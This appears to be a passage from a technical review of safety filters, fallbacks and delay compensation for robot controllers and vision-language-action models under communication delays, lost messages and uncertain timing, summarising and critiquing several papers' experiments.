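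Beger and colleagues calculate how large a disturbance each arrangement can tolerate per step. Let $\Delta$ be the reserve in the barrier condition, converted into an allowable error in the state. For the same reserve, the limits are

$$\bar{w}_{\text{local}} = \Delta, \qquad \bar{w}_{\text{remote}} = \frac{\Delta}{G} - d_u.$$

The number $G$ describes how disturbances add up during the delay and over the planned steps, and $d_u$ covers any delay that the predictor does not account for. If errors neither grow nor shrink and the condition only requires $h$ to be non-negative at the next step, a delay of seven steps gives $G = 8$. The remote controller then tolerates at most one-eighth of the disturbance, because eight disturbances can add up before its command has taken effect.

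Beger and colleagues tested the arrangements on a simulated three-joint robot arm that had 45 seconds to move past obstacles. The delay was 35 ms, or seven steps. They estimated from runs without disturbances that the local filter could tolerate disturbances up to 0.01 and the remote one up to 0.0025. They then ran each arrangement 50 times with disturbances up to 0.002 and 50 times with disturbances up to 0.004.

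| Arrangement | Largest disturbance | Safe runs | Safe and on time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local filter | 0.002 | 50 | 44 | 33.3 s |
| Remote condition | 0.002 | 50 | 46 | 30.0 s |
| Combined | 0.002 | 50 | 45 | 31.2 s |
| Local filter | 0.004 | 50 | 44 | 35.6 s |
| Remote condition | 0.004 | 43 | 38 | 34.7 s |
| Combined | 0.004 | 50 | 44 | 35.6 s |

With small disturbances, all three arrangements were safe, and the remote one was about 10% faster than the local one because it could plan around obstacles early. With larger disturbances, the remote one violated the safety condition in seven runs, as the calculation had suggested it might. The combined arrangement stayed safe and had the smoothest commands. Beger and colleagues describe its performance as intermediate, but with the larger disturbances it was no faster than the local filter.

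The local filter received the exact current state instantly, which a real filter could only approximate. The delay was also constant, and no messages were lost. A real robot may read its joint angles almost immediately but depend on a slow camera to locate a person. Its local filter then has old data about the person and still needs a margin for the person's movement. If the server stops sending commands, the local filter also needs a substitute for the nominal command, such as a command to stop.

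### A fallback that needs data

A fallback that relies on the same outdated data as the policy may be no safer. Full braking on a straight road needs hardly any data, but rolling an aircraft's wings level requires a measurement of its attitude, and balancing a Segway requires a measurement of its tilt. The designer therefore has to calculate the recoverable set for the data the fallback will have.

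Suppose a car's camera fails on a bend with a radius of 50 m, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² with its wheels straight. From 10 m/s it stops after 10 m, about 1 m off its original path. From 20 m/s it stops after 40 m, about 14 m off the path. This fallback may be acceptable at 10 m/s but is dangerous at 20 m/s. If the car has stored the steering commands for the bend, as Black-Box Simplex would allow, it can follow the road more closely. The error still grows with distance, because the car cannot correct for a slippery patch or a crosswind.

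The monitor should also track the age of each sensor's data separately. If only the camera fails, the fallback can still use the wheel and motion sensors. If the motion sensors fail too, the monitor has to switch to a simpler fallback that doesn't need them before their data become too old. Some machines have no manoeuvre that works without data. A drone, for example, can't hover without its attitude sensors, so a second sensor may be the only protection.

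### When the policy and the monitor fail together

If the policy and the monitor share a processor, one fault can disable both. An overloaded processor makes the policy's data older and delays the monitor that should detect this. Mehmood and colleagues recommend separate hardware for the unverified controllers, so that they cannot crash the operating system the decision module depends on.

Borghoff and colleagues found a related problem in their experiments. At first, the program that steered each vehicle also had to carry out the safety monitor's veto. When they simulated a compromised steering program that ignored the veto, the monitor prevented none of the resulting collisions. They then added a separate gate that passed commands to the autopilot only if the monitor had approved them, and this prevented all of the collisions. But the whole simulation ran on one workstation, so the tests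 don't show what would happen if a shared computer failed.

A designer can protect against that failure by putting the fallback and a timer in the motor controller. Each approved command carries an expiry time calculated from the time stamp of the measurement. If no newer command arrives by then, the motor controller starts the fallback without waiting for the monitor. For the vehicle last measured at 15 m and 10 m/s, with brakes that take 0.1 seconds to respond, the command would expire 0.199 seconds after the measurement, so the vehicle would still brake in time if the main computer crashed.

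The timer needs its own clock, because a command timed by the main computer's clock would never expire if that clock stopped. The two clocks must also agree closely enough for the expiry time to be correct. The motor controller must be able to carry out the whole fallback on its own, which is easy for a car that only has to brake. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback needs a second computer with its own attitude sensors and power supply.

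## Training the learned policy to cope with delay

A filter or fallback can keep a machine safe when its data are old, but it cannot make a policy that ignores delay perform well. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and its policy steers towards the centre line at 0.5 m/s for every 10 cm of measured distance from it. The robot's distance from the line follows the same equation as the cart that approached a wall, with $\gamma = 5$ per second, so its swings grow once the delay exceeds 314 ms. If the policy's data are 350 ms old, a filter with fresh readings can keep the robot off the walls, but the robot will still swing from side to side and the filter will have to correct it on every swing.

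The policy could avoid this by using its recent commands to predict the present distance. A designer could write this calculation by hand for the corridor. For a walking robot or a gripper that handles soft objects, there is often no accurate model, so researchers train the policy to make up for the delay.

### What the policy has to know

Designers can train the policy on the augmented state, which consists of the last observation and the commands issued since. They can then use an ordinary learning algorithm, with the reward for each command averaged over all the present states consistent with the augmented state.

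The policy's input grows with the delay. For an arm with seven joint commands, a delay of ten steps adds 70 numbers, and Zhan and colleagues point out that the learner then needs much more data. Alves Neto describes an alternative, a recurrent network, which compresses the history into an internal memory that it updates at every step. The designer doesn't have to choose a history length, but training is harder because a reward may depend on events many steps earlier.

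Another approach is to estimate the present state, or a probability distribution over it called a belief, and give the result to the policy. This keeps the input small, but errors can build up because each step is predicted from the previous prediction. If the estimator and the policy are trained separately on recorded data, the policy may also steer the robot into states that are rare in the data, where the estimator is least accurate. Wrong estimates can then lead to even less familiar states. Zhan and colleagues train the two together, using only data recorded without delay, and report better results than earlier methods on simulated walking and goal-reaching tasks.

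Neither approach can recover information that is missing from the old data. A command that earns a high average reward can still cause a crash in the rare case that an obstacle has moved unexpectedly.

### A team of robots that communicate by radio

In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2024) trained a controller and a predictor for robots that must not collide. Each robot knows its own state but learns the states of nearby robots from radio messages, which arrive late.

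An ordinary barrier function for the whole team would require every robot to know the states and commands of all the others. Ballotta and Talak instead define a distributed control barrier function $h(w_i)$, where $w_i$ contains the states of robot $i$'s neighbours relative to its own. It is non-negative exactly when robot $i$ is far enough from its neighbours. In every permitted situation, the robot and its neighbours must also have commands $u_{\mathcal{N}_i}$ that satisfy

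$$\dot{h}(w_i,u_{\mathcal{N}_i}) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(w_i)).$$

Ballotta and Talak prove that the whole team stays safe if sufficiently smooth controllers satisfy this condition for every robot. The theorem assumes that messages arrive instantly.

The condition contains the neighbours' commands, so a robot cannot check it alone. The robots could agree on safe commands by exchanging several rounds of messages, but each round would take time. Ballotta and Talak therefore give every robot a copy of the same graph neural network. It processes each neighbour's data in the same way and combines the results with an operation such as a sum or a maximum, so it works for any number of neighbours in any order.

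One such network represents $h$, and another calculates a correction to the nominal command. Training penalises the networks if $h$ has the wrong sign, if the barrier condition fails or if the corrections are large. After training, the robots use only the correction network. Nothing checks the barrier condition while they move, and Ballotta and Talak did not formally verify the learned $h$. The theorem that motivates the design therefore does not guarantee that these robots are safe.

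Each robot sends its state, its previous command and a time stamp. The receiver calculates the age of the data, and a third network uses that age to predict the sender's current relative state. Training all three networks at once failed. The predictor has to learn how the robots move, which depends on the controller, while the controller has to learn to work with the predictor's errors. Ballotta and Talak therefore alternated between ten updates to the predictor and ten to the other two networks.

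Ten simulated robots moved in a square with sides of length 3. Each robot headed straight for its goal, and two robots counted as colliding if their centres came within 0.1 of each other. In one version the controller set each robot's velocity directly, and in the other the robots steered like cars. The delays were random and grew with the number of neighbours. In the setting with the longest delays for the velocity-controlled robots, a robot with three neighbours had an average delay of 0.07 seconds. A neighbour at full speed covers almost 0.03 in that time, more than a quarter of the collision distance.

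The safety rate was the share of runs without any collision. Without delay, it was 100% for the velocity-controlled robots, even with twice as many robots in the same space, and over 80% for the cars. Ballotta and Talak plot the rates under delay without giving numbers, but they report that ignoring the delay severely reduced safety and that the predictor "sizably increases the safety rate". For the velocity-controlled robots, the controller with the predictor had also trained under delay, so prediction may not explain all of the improvement. The car test isolates the predictor's effect better because its controller had trained without delay.

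Each rate comes from 100 runs, so even a perfect score is limited evidence. A controller that causes a collision in 3% of runs would complete 100 runs without one about one time in twenty. Safety also fell when Ballotta and Talak added robots at the two longer delay settings, partly because more neighbours meant longer delays than in training.

The controller almost never gave a correction of exactly zero, so the velocity-controlled robots stopped slightly away from their goals, and farther away when delays were longer. A variant that turned off the correction when the learned barrier condition seemed to hold brought almost all of them to their goals, but its safety rate was lower.

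Lost messages are a more serious problem. The robots discard messages older than a fixed limit, and a neighbour with no recent messages disappears from the controller's input. If no neighbours remain, the correction is zero. A robot whose radio fails would therefore drive straight towards its goal, whereas the switching rule in the previous section would start the fallback.

### Correcting the observations of an unchanged policy

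Retraining is not always possible, for example when a company has bought a controller it cannot change. In *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (May 2026), Mednikov and Gal leave the policies of a multi-agent team unchanged and instead correct the observations those policies receive.

One method combines a recurrent network, which predicts how a neighbour's state changes from step to step, with a Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against measurements according to their uncertainty. When a late message arrives, the program returns to its estimate for the message's time stamp, corrects that estimate and predicts forward to the present. If no message arrives, it keeps predicting from the last confirmed state. The method requires time stamps, a fixed control rate and messages that arrive in the order they were sent.

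Mednikov and Gal tested the correction in six simulated environments, including a chase, a shared carrying task and a two-legged walker whose joints were controlled by different agents. Without correction, the walker's performance collapsed at even the shortest delays. With it, the walker kept a stable gait over a much wider range. A simpler Kalman filter that assumed nearly steady motion failed on the walker, but did about as well as the learned model in one of the carrying tasks. In two environments, they also compared the correction with Rainbow Delay Compensation, a method that builds the correction into the policy's training, and the two performed similarly.

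These tests measured reward, not collisions. The uncertainty that the Kalman filter calculates also can't simply be used as a safety margin. To save time, Mednikov and Gal assume that an existing error stays the same size from one step to the next. In an unstable machine such as the Segway, errors grow, so the calculated uncertainty can be too small.

### Moving while the model computes

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Many of them output a chunk, which is a sequence of perhaps 50 future actions. With synchronous inference, the robot carries out part of a chunk and then waits for the next one. With asynchronous inference, it continues with the old chunk while the model computes the new one.

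Asynchronous inference reduces the time the robot needs to react to a change. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calculates worst-case reaction times of 559 ms for synchronous inference and 59 ms for asynchronous inference, for one model on a fast graphics card. The synchronous time is longer because the robot first finishes half a second of planned actions.

But the model computes the new chunk from an old image. If this takes $d$ control steps, the first $d$ actions are obsolete when the chunk arrives, and the robot starts with the next one. That action may not fit the robot's present position or continue smoothly from the previous action. The rest of the chunk can't account for anything that happened after the image was taken.

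VLASH, the method of Tang and colleagues, corrects for the robot's own movement. The robot already knows which actions it will carry out while the model computes, so it can estimate where they will take it:

$$\hat{s}_{t+d} = s_t + a_t + a_{t+1} + \dots + a_{t+d-1}.$$

This formula applies when each action is a change in position. The model receives this future robot state together with the current image. It needs extra training because existing models rely mostly on the image. Tang and colleagues pair the same image with several later robot states and the actions that followed each one, so the model can predict the right actions only if it uses the state.

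On Kinetix, a set of simulated tasks such as catching and balancing, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs at a delay of four steps, compared with 51.2% for asynchronous inference without correction. A real robot arm using VLASH returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves, while the same model returned none with any of the three other inference methods tested. The ball's position was still out of date, because the robot's actions do not determine where the ball goes.

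A fast correction head can respond to such changes. It is a small network that runs at every control step and uses the newest image to adjust the next action in the chunk. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, May 2026) compared it with VLASH and two other methods. On Kinetix, with a delay of eight steps, the correction head solved more than 90% of tasks, which was more than VLASH solved. The uncorrected policy solved fewer than 40%. The table gives approximate success rates for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

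| Method | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| Correction head | 70% | 58% |

VLASH's figures are an upper bound because it received true future robot states instead of estimates in the LIBERO tests. LIBERO's scenes also change slowly, which hides the main weakness of predicting only the robot's own motion. At delays of 4 to 15 steps, the correction head led by about ten percentage points.

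On the graphics card Agouzoul used for timing, the main model took about 405 ms per chunk, or 20 steps at 50 commands a second, and the correction head took 7 ms. Running the head for all 50 actions adds about 75% to the computation for each chunk. VLASH adds almost none, but the designer has to choose the range of delays for training. In a Kinetix test with longer chunks, training for delays up to 15 steps instead of 4 improved results at long delays but lowered them by almost ten percentage points at short delays. Agouzoul tested only fixed delays, all in simulation.

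### A barrier between old and new plans

*Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents FreeBar, a method that needs no training. It works with models that generate a chunk of actions from random numbers over several steps. At each step, FreeBar nudges the new chunk towards the remaining actions of the old one.

Let $\hat{a}_i$ be the model's current estimate of action $i$ in the new chunk and $\bar{a}_i$ the old chunk's action for the same moment. FreeBar measures the disagreement between the two chunks as

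$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,\lVert \hat{a}_i - \bar{a}_i\rVert^2$$

and makes the smallest correction that satisfies

$$\dot{E} \ \le\ -\frac{\alpha E}{1-t}.$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1 while the model generates the chunk, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. In an idealised continuous process, the disagreement at time $t$ is at most $(1-t)^{\alpha}$ times its initial value, so it disappears by the end. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the actions the robot carries out from the old chunk during the computation. It then decreases to zero for later actions, so the model can change them freely.

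This barrier constrains how consistent two action sequences are with each other. It does not prevent collisions, because $E$ contains no obstacles, forces or distances. If a person's hand has moved into the path of the old plan, the constraint can pull the start of the new plan towards the hand. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment makes the robot less reactive in fast-changing situations. They also say that their result does not formally guarantee forward invariance, because the real process has only a few steps and they cap the correction to keep it stable.

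The baselines for FreeBar were uncorrected asynchronous inference and Real-Time Chunking, an earlier method that also aligns successive chunks but needs more computation. In the last two rows, a real humanoid robot sorted moving objects from a conveyor belt, with 30 attempts per setting. GR00T and $\pi_0$ are vision-language-action models, and RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks.

| Test | No correction | Real-Time Chunking | FreeBar |
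|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetix, delay of 4 steps | 49.0% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| RoboCasa with GR00T, delay of 3 steps | 68.6% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| RoboCasa with $\pi_0$, delay of 3 steps | 31.2% | 31.7% | 36.3% |
| Conveyor belt with $\pi_0$, 6 actions per chunk | 57% | 73% | 90% |
| Conveyor belt with $\pi_0$, 12 actions per chunk | 63% | 77% | 77% |

FreeBar's advantage on the conveyor belt disappeared when the robot carried out 12 actions before switching to a new chunk. FreeBar's lower computing time is a more consistent benefit. With $\pi_0$ on the real robot, it took 86 ms per chunk, compared with 133 ms for Real-Time Chunking.

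VLASH scored 81.7% on Kinetix in a similar test with the same delay, which suggests that training can help more than aligning the chunks afterwards. But the two results come from separate experiments, and Tang and colleagues estimated the robot's future state by running the simulator forward, which may be more accurate than estimating it on a real robot.

### Using a delay-aware policy with a filter

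A safety filter can limit what the policy may do, even in failed runs or new situations, because the filter's proof does not depend on the policy. A higher success rate from training does not provide that limit, but training does make the filter's corrections less frequent. In the corridor, for example, a policy that accounts for its recent commands brings the robot to the centre line, so the filter has little to correct.

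Like a predictor, the policy needs a record of the commands the robot carried out. Suppose the corridor policy asks for a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s for 350 ms and the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. If the policy estimates the robot's position by adding up its own proposals, the estimate will be off by 7 cm. VLASH would make the same kind of error if it used the planned actions, and FreeBar would align the new chunk with actions the filter had already changed.

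Training with the filter on lets the policy learn from the filter's corrections, but may also teach it to rely on them, as in the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues. Training therefore also has to penalise proposed actions that the filter rejects.

With a vision-language-action model, the filter has to check each action just before the robot carries it out. At 50 commands a second, the last action in a chunk of 50 takes effect about a second after the first, so if the filter checked the whole chunk at once, its data would be about a second old by the last action. The filter also has to run after the correction head, which could otherwise turn an approved action into an unsafe one.

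## When the delay is unknown, variable or random

Every method so far needs some figure for the delay. A predictor needs the most precise figure, because the theorem of Molnar and colleagues assumes an exact prediction. On a real robot, the designer has to measure the delay, and it may change later, for example when other machines join the network.

A predictor that assumes the wrong delay loses much of its benefit. One example is the cart that approaches a wall at a speed proportional to its distance, with $\gamma = 5$ per second. Without prediction, the cart passes through the wall if the delay exceeds 74 ms. Exact prediction removes this limit, but a predictor that accounts for only half of the delay raises the limit to just 97 ms.

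Assuming too long a delay can also be unsafe. Suppose a robot's commands take 0.1 seconds to act, but its filter assumes 0.3 seconds. The robot has been retreating from a wall at 1 m/s, and the filter reversed the command 0.1 seconds ago. The filter's prediction includes 0.2 seconds of retreat that the robot has already completed, so the predicted position is 20 cm too far from the wall.

The table shows what each method needs in four cases.

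| Delay | Margin or worst-case filter | Predictor | Monitor with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant but unknown | An upper bound | An estimate, and a margin for its error | An upper bound |
| Varying, with time stamps | The age of each measurement | The age, and the times at which past commands acted | The age |
| Varying, without time stamps | An upper bound | Upper and lower bounds, and a check of every delay between them | The time since the last message, plus the longest delay before it arrived |
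| Random, with lost messages | The longest gap, or an accepted probability of failure | A record of which commands arrived | An age limit, and a fallback that works without messages |

### Estimating a constant delay

If the delay is constant, a filter can work it out from the machine's motion. Kim, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation*, start with an interval that certainly contains the input delay. Their filter takes a state from a short time ago and simulates the motion since then for different delays $D$. It keeps only the delays that satisfy

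$$\lVert \hat{x}_D(t) - x(t)\rVert \le \varepsilon(t),$$

where $\hat{x}_D(t)$ is the simulated present state, $x(t)$ is the measured one and $\varepsilon(t)$ is a bound on the error that the true delay could produce. The interval can shrink but never grow, and the safety margin shrinks with it.

This works only while the commands change. If a vehicle has kept a constant speed, the predicted motion is the same for every delay. The first command that gives information about the delay might then be an emergency stop, which is too late to start learning it. A designer could avoid this by having the vehicle vary its speed slightly before it comes near an obstacle.

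Kim and colleagues simulated a truck following another truck, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and an initial uncertainty of two seconds. An earlier method with a fixed margin kept an average of 4.77 m more than the required distance, and the new method kept 0.51 m more. Over five delays between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, the new method reduced the average excess from 4.39 m to 0.51 m, or by about 88%, although the paper claims 99.78%. The new method needs an accurate model, and Kim and colleagues leave varying delays to future work.

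### Looking several steps ahead

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* presents a filter that never estimates the delay. For a linear plant $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, an ordinary discrete-time filter checks $h$ one step ahead, but with an input delay the new command cannot affect the state being checked.

The predictive filter checks $h$ after $\ell$ steps instead, as if the machine held the new command throughout:

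$$h\big(A^{\ell}x_k + (I + A + \dots + A^{\ell-1})B\,u\big) \ \ge\ \gamma\,h(x_k).$$

If $h$ is linear in the state, this condition is linear in the command. The paper proves that a command held for long enough influences $h$ by the end of the horizon, even if its effect starts several steps late. If every held command satisfies the condition, $h$ stays non-negative at the end of each block of $\ell$ steps.

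In the simulations, the filter replaces its command at every step instead of holding it, and its matrices $A$ and $B$ leave out the delay. The proof therefore doesn't cover the simulated delayed system.

The simplest simulation has a point mass with a speed limit of 0.5, a delay of one step and $\gamma = 0.6$. The mass broke its limits under the ordinary filter but stayed within them under a filter with a three-step horizon. In each step, the ordinary filter lets the speed rise by at most 0.4 times the remaining room below the limit. If the policy always asks for more speed, the delayed increases take the mass to 0.2, 0.4, 0.52 and then 0.56. With a three-step horizon, the allowed increase is a third as large, and the speed approaches 0.5 without passing it.

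For a speed limit, the longer horizon therefore helps by making the filter gentler, as a smaller $\gamma$ did for the cart. The paper reports that the limits held when the horizon was longer than the delay, but a horizon longer than the delay isn't enough for every choice of parameters. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the same three-step filter would let the speed reach 0.504.

In the second simulation, of an aircraft with two rotors, the filter ignored the time the aircraft takes to tilt. It failed with horizons of 40 ms but succeeded with horizons of 100 ms for horizontal motion and 400 ms for vertical motion. The designer still needs a rough upper bound on the delay, or enough tests to find a suitable horizon.

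### Why time stamps matter

When the delay varies, time stamps let the filter use the actual age of each measurement instead of the maximum possible age. Suppose the braking vehicle's data are between 0.05 and 0.3 seconds old. At 10 m/s, a reading that is 0.05 seconds old needs a margin of 0.81 m. Without time stamps, the filter has to use a margin of 5.02 m for every reading, because any of them could be 0.3 seconds old.

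Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If a vehicle measures 15 m to a wall and then 13 m, but the readings arrive in reverse, the filter may act on the older reading of 15 m. Numbering the messages prevents this and reveals any losses, but it doesn't show how old each reading is.

If the filter's and sensor's clocks are not synchronized, the filter can use its own clock to bound the age of a measurement. It sends numbered requests, and the sensor attaches the latest number it has received to each new measurement. The filter sent that request before the sensor took the measurement, so the measurement is no older than the request.

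*Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 thesis, calls delays without time stamps "anonymous". With these delays, the learner can't determine which observation is newest or which of its actions has taken effect. The thesis reports no known reinforcement learning research on anonymous observation or action delays. It describes one method for delays over Wi-Fi that adds the current observation and action delays, along with the pending commands, to the policy's input.

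Commands can carry time stamps too. If no command takes longer than 0.3 seconds to arrive, the motor controller can use the stamps to carry out each command exactly 0.3 seconds after the filter issues it. The delay is then constant, so prediction works well, but a command that arrives after 0.05 seconds has to wait another 0.25 seconds.

A filter's own clock can also cause failures. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) simulates two robots that must stay one metre apart as their paths cross. Its standard filter requires a larger distance at first and reduces it according to a local clock. When the simulation disturbed the network, the barrier value dropped below zero, no command could satisfy the condition, and the robots crashed. The paper's alternative condition uses only the robots' positions and no clock, but old position data could still make it wrong.

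### A certificate for a range of delays

*Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (Silano, 2026) studies a drone whose commands take effect after a delay known only to lie within an interval. The drone has six rotors but only four quantities to control (total thrust and three turning moments), so many combinations of rotor speeds produce the same thrust and moments. Some of these combinations leave the drone unable to respond quickly to a gust, because changing the speed of a slow rotor barely changes its thrust, and a very fast rotor already needs most of its torque to overcome drag.

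Silano measures how quickly a drone can change its thrust and moments, and calls this its readiness. The barrier function is the readiness minus a minimum value. The filter sends a command every 2 ms, and each rotor's speed controller carries it out at its own unknown time within that interval. A margin built from Lipschitz constants could guarantee that readiness stayed at or above the minimum only for delays up to 0.63 ms, although the filter had tolerated delays of 1 to 10 ms in earlier simulations.

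The new certificate avoids Lipschitz constants by calculating the worst case directly:

1. For every moment, the filter lists the commands that could be acting on a rotor. Always applying the largest torque on the list gives the rotor's highest possible speed, and always applying the smallest gives its lowest.
2. A rotor's contribution to readiness rises with speed up to a certain point and then falls. Its lowest value within the range of possible speeds is therefore at one end of the range, so the filter only has to compare the two ends.
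3. Combining the lowest contributions of all six rotors gives the lowest possible readiness. This takes 12 evaluations instead of a search through all 64 combinations of highest and lowest speeds.
4. The filter accepts the command if this lowest value stays above the floor until the command has certainly taken effect. Otherwise it mixes in a fallback torque, one-third of the maximum, which brings every rotor to the speed where it contributes most.

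When the model and measurements are exact and one command passes the filter, the fallback torque will pass at the next step. The filter therefore always has a safe command available, provided it has one at the start.

The range of possible speeds depends on how much the delay varies. For rotor $i$,

$$v_i^{+} - v_i^{-} \ \le\ \frac{\Delta d}{m_i}\sum_j \lvert \tau_{j,i} - \tau_{j-1,i}\rvert,$$

where $\Delta d$ is the difference between the longest and shortest delay, $m_i$ is the rotor's inertia, and the sum adds up the changes in torque that may be taking effect. If the delay is constant and known, $\Delta d$ is zero and the calculation becomes an exact prediction. A long, steady delay therefore needs no margin, while a short, irregular one does. Smooth commands also reduce the margin, because it doesn't matter when a rotor switches between two nearly equal torques.

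Suppose the braking vehicle has held a speed of 10 m/s and its brakes respond after 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. It may travel up to 3 m before the brakes respond, so the filter has to command full braking 13 m from the wall. If the filter had no record of past commands and had to allow for acceleration, it would need 15.02 m. In general, the filter has to allow for a dangerous command taking effect as early as possible and a safe one as late as possible.

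### Comparing the filters

Silano simulated 50 missions with a delay of 10 ms that varied by up to 2 ms either way. In 34 missions, the drone could follow its instructions exactly without going below the floor. In the other 16, following them exactly would have taken the drone below the floor, so every filter had to give up some accuracy to keep it ready.

For these 16 harder missions, the table shows how many violated the floor and what the median tracking error was, relative to the filter that only predicts. The gain is the constant $\alpha$ in the barrier condition, and a higher gain lets readiness fall faster towards the floor.

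| Filter | Violations, gain 5 | Error, gain 5 | Violations, gain 20 | Error, gain 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | 16 | 0.94 | 16 | 1.15 |
| Prediction only | 2 | 1.00 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Prediction with input-to-state-safety term | 0 | 1.19 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Prediction with Lipschitz margin | 0 | 2.39 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Prediction with local Lipschitz margin | 0 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Certificate | 0 | 1.19 | 0 | 1.30 |

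In the 34 easier missions, prediction alone never violated the floor, and its median error was the same as the certificate's. Ignoring the delay caused three violations at the higher gain and more than doubled the error at both gains. The Lipschitz margin made the error 7.7 times as large at the lower gain but did not raise the median error at the higher gain.

A violation here means the drone was less able to respond to gusts than intended, not that it crashed. The violations with prediction alone were also small. In the worst case in the table, the volume of the set of possible changes in thrust and moments fell about 1% below the floor.

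The differences grew when each rotor had its own random delay, as in real hardware. In the harder missions, prediction alone failed 11 times at the lower gain and 16 times at the higher one. The input-to-state-safety filter failed 4 and 16 times at the same gains, even though Silano had tuned it after the fact for the best possible performance. The certificate had no violations, because its worst case already covered rotors switching separately.

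These results favour combining prediction with a margin for the remaining uncertainty, but they don't show that the certificate is always the best way to calculate that margin. At the higher gain, the local Lipschitz margin was also safe when the rotors switched together, and it reduced accuracy less, but it has no formal guarantee.

Computing the certificate takes about 10 microseconds on a laptop-class processor, and a complete filter step takes 0.57 ms. The certificate requires that each rotor's speed depend only on its own torque and that more torque never make the rotor slower. Braking in a straight line has a similar property, since more acceleration always brings the vehicle closer to the wall. Steering around a post does not, because turning farther left may help or hurt depending on where the robot is. Systems without this property would need a more general and probably more cautious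 calculation.

All the evidence comes from one simulated drone whose delays stayed within the assumed interval, with no lost or reordered messages. When Silano added a motor lag that the filters didn't account for, the certificate still kept the drone above the floor, but only narrowly, and its guarantee was no longer valid.

### When messages disappear

If messages can disappear at random, the delay has no upper limit. Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei (2025), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints*, therefore calculate a probability of staying safe. They consider a linear plant with random noise and a remote controller. Measurements reach the controller after a known, constant delay, or not at all. Commands can also disappear, in which case the motor repeats the last command it received. The controller doesn't find out which commands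 arrived.

Their certificate $B$ works like the Krasovskii certificate described earlier, but it also depends on the controller's estimates and on the commands it sent and the motor applied. If $B$ is at most $\eta$ at the start, at least $\beta$ in the unsafe region and expected to rise by at most $c$ per step, the probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is at least

$$1 - \frac{\eta + cT}{\beta}.$$

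The delay and the loss rates affect this formula indirectly, through a matrix inequality that the certificate and the controller must satisfy. A longer delay adds more past states and commands to that inequality. If commands arrive with probability $q$, one of its terms has the weight $(1-q)/q$, which is 0.11 when 90% of commands arrive and 1 when only half do. A less reliable network therefore makes it harder to find any certificate.

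The example is an electrical circuit with a measurement delay of three steps, in which 93% of measurements and 90% of commands arrive. Akbarzadeh and colleagues find $\eta = 0.0228$, $\beta = 0.3131$ and $c = 0.0000763$, which gives a safety probability of at least 90% over 100 steps. This lower bound falls to 68% over 1,000 steps and to zero after about 3,800. The circuit stayed safe in 20 simulated runs with delays of up to three steps, but the same controller violated the safety condition when the delay was four steps.

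The printed proof has two gaps. The controller's estimate uses the average arrival rate of measurements at every step, so the formula requires the delayed measurement even when the network has lost it. The proof also requires the certificate to be large only in cases where the plant's state and the controller's estimate are both in the unsafe region, but with old data the plant may become unsafe while the estimate is still outside that region.

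The message losses are also assumed to be independent, which may not hold for a moving robot. If it drives behind a metal shelf, it may lose ten messages in a row. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* gives a related example, in which the delay to a flying robot depends on its distance from the computer.

A fallback triggered by a timer can restore a firm limit on data age. The braking vehicle, last measured 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, had to begin braking before its data were 0.30 seconds old. If measurements arrive every 0.05 seconds, five losses in a row use up this time. At a loss rate of 7%, this would happen about once every nine hours if losses were independent, but it could happen much more often if they came in bursts. With this fallback, the loss rate determines how often the vehicle stops unnecessarily, while its safety depends on the timer and the brakes.

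### Tests that could settle the question

The truck, the point mass, the drone and the circuit each had a different kind of delay, so their results don't show which method works best on a real network. A fair test would run each filter on the same machine, with the same learned policy and recorded delays. The recordings should come from real hardware with synchronised clocks and include lost messages, bursts and separate delays for each actuator. Silano names flight tests with measured speed-controller delays as a next step.

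Designers should set their delay bounds using one set of recordings and test the filters on another. Otherwise, they can't tell how often real delays exceed a bound that seemed safe. Besides counting violations, researchers should measure how severe they are, how often each filter intervenes and how well the machine completes its task. To conclude with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than one in a thousand runs, they would need about 3,000 independent runs without a violation.

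Designers could use prediction with a small margin if it did as well as the more elaborate methods. If real delays regularly exceeded the bounds, a fallback that starts in time would matter more than a better margin.

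## What a guarantee can promise when the present state is hidden

A safety filter should keep the system safe under any nominal policy, but when its data is old, it may have to reject almost every command to do so. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) study mathematically when a filter can guarantee safety under any nominal policy and how useful such a filter can be. Their preprint is labeled "Draft v0.5" and contains proofs but no experiments.

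### Why testing one command at a time fails

Suppose a filter tests each proposed command separately and wrongly passes an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the filter starts the fallback after every refusal, the risk at each step is at most 5%. But many planners respond to a refusal by proposing something else. Wan and colleagues give an example in which every available command is unsafe and a separate noisy reading decides each test. The probability that at least one of $k$ commands passes is

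$$1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The policy does not have to be malicious. It only has to keep trying until something passes.

These figures assume that the tests err independently. If the tests always err together, retrying adds no risk, but if their errors never coincide, the risk is 5% times the number of tries and reaches 100% after 20. A designer who knows only the error rate of a single test can't tell which case applies.

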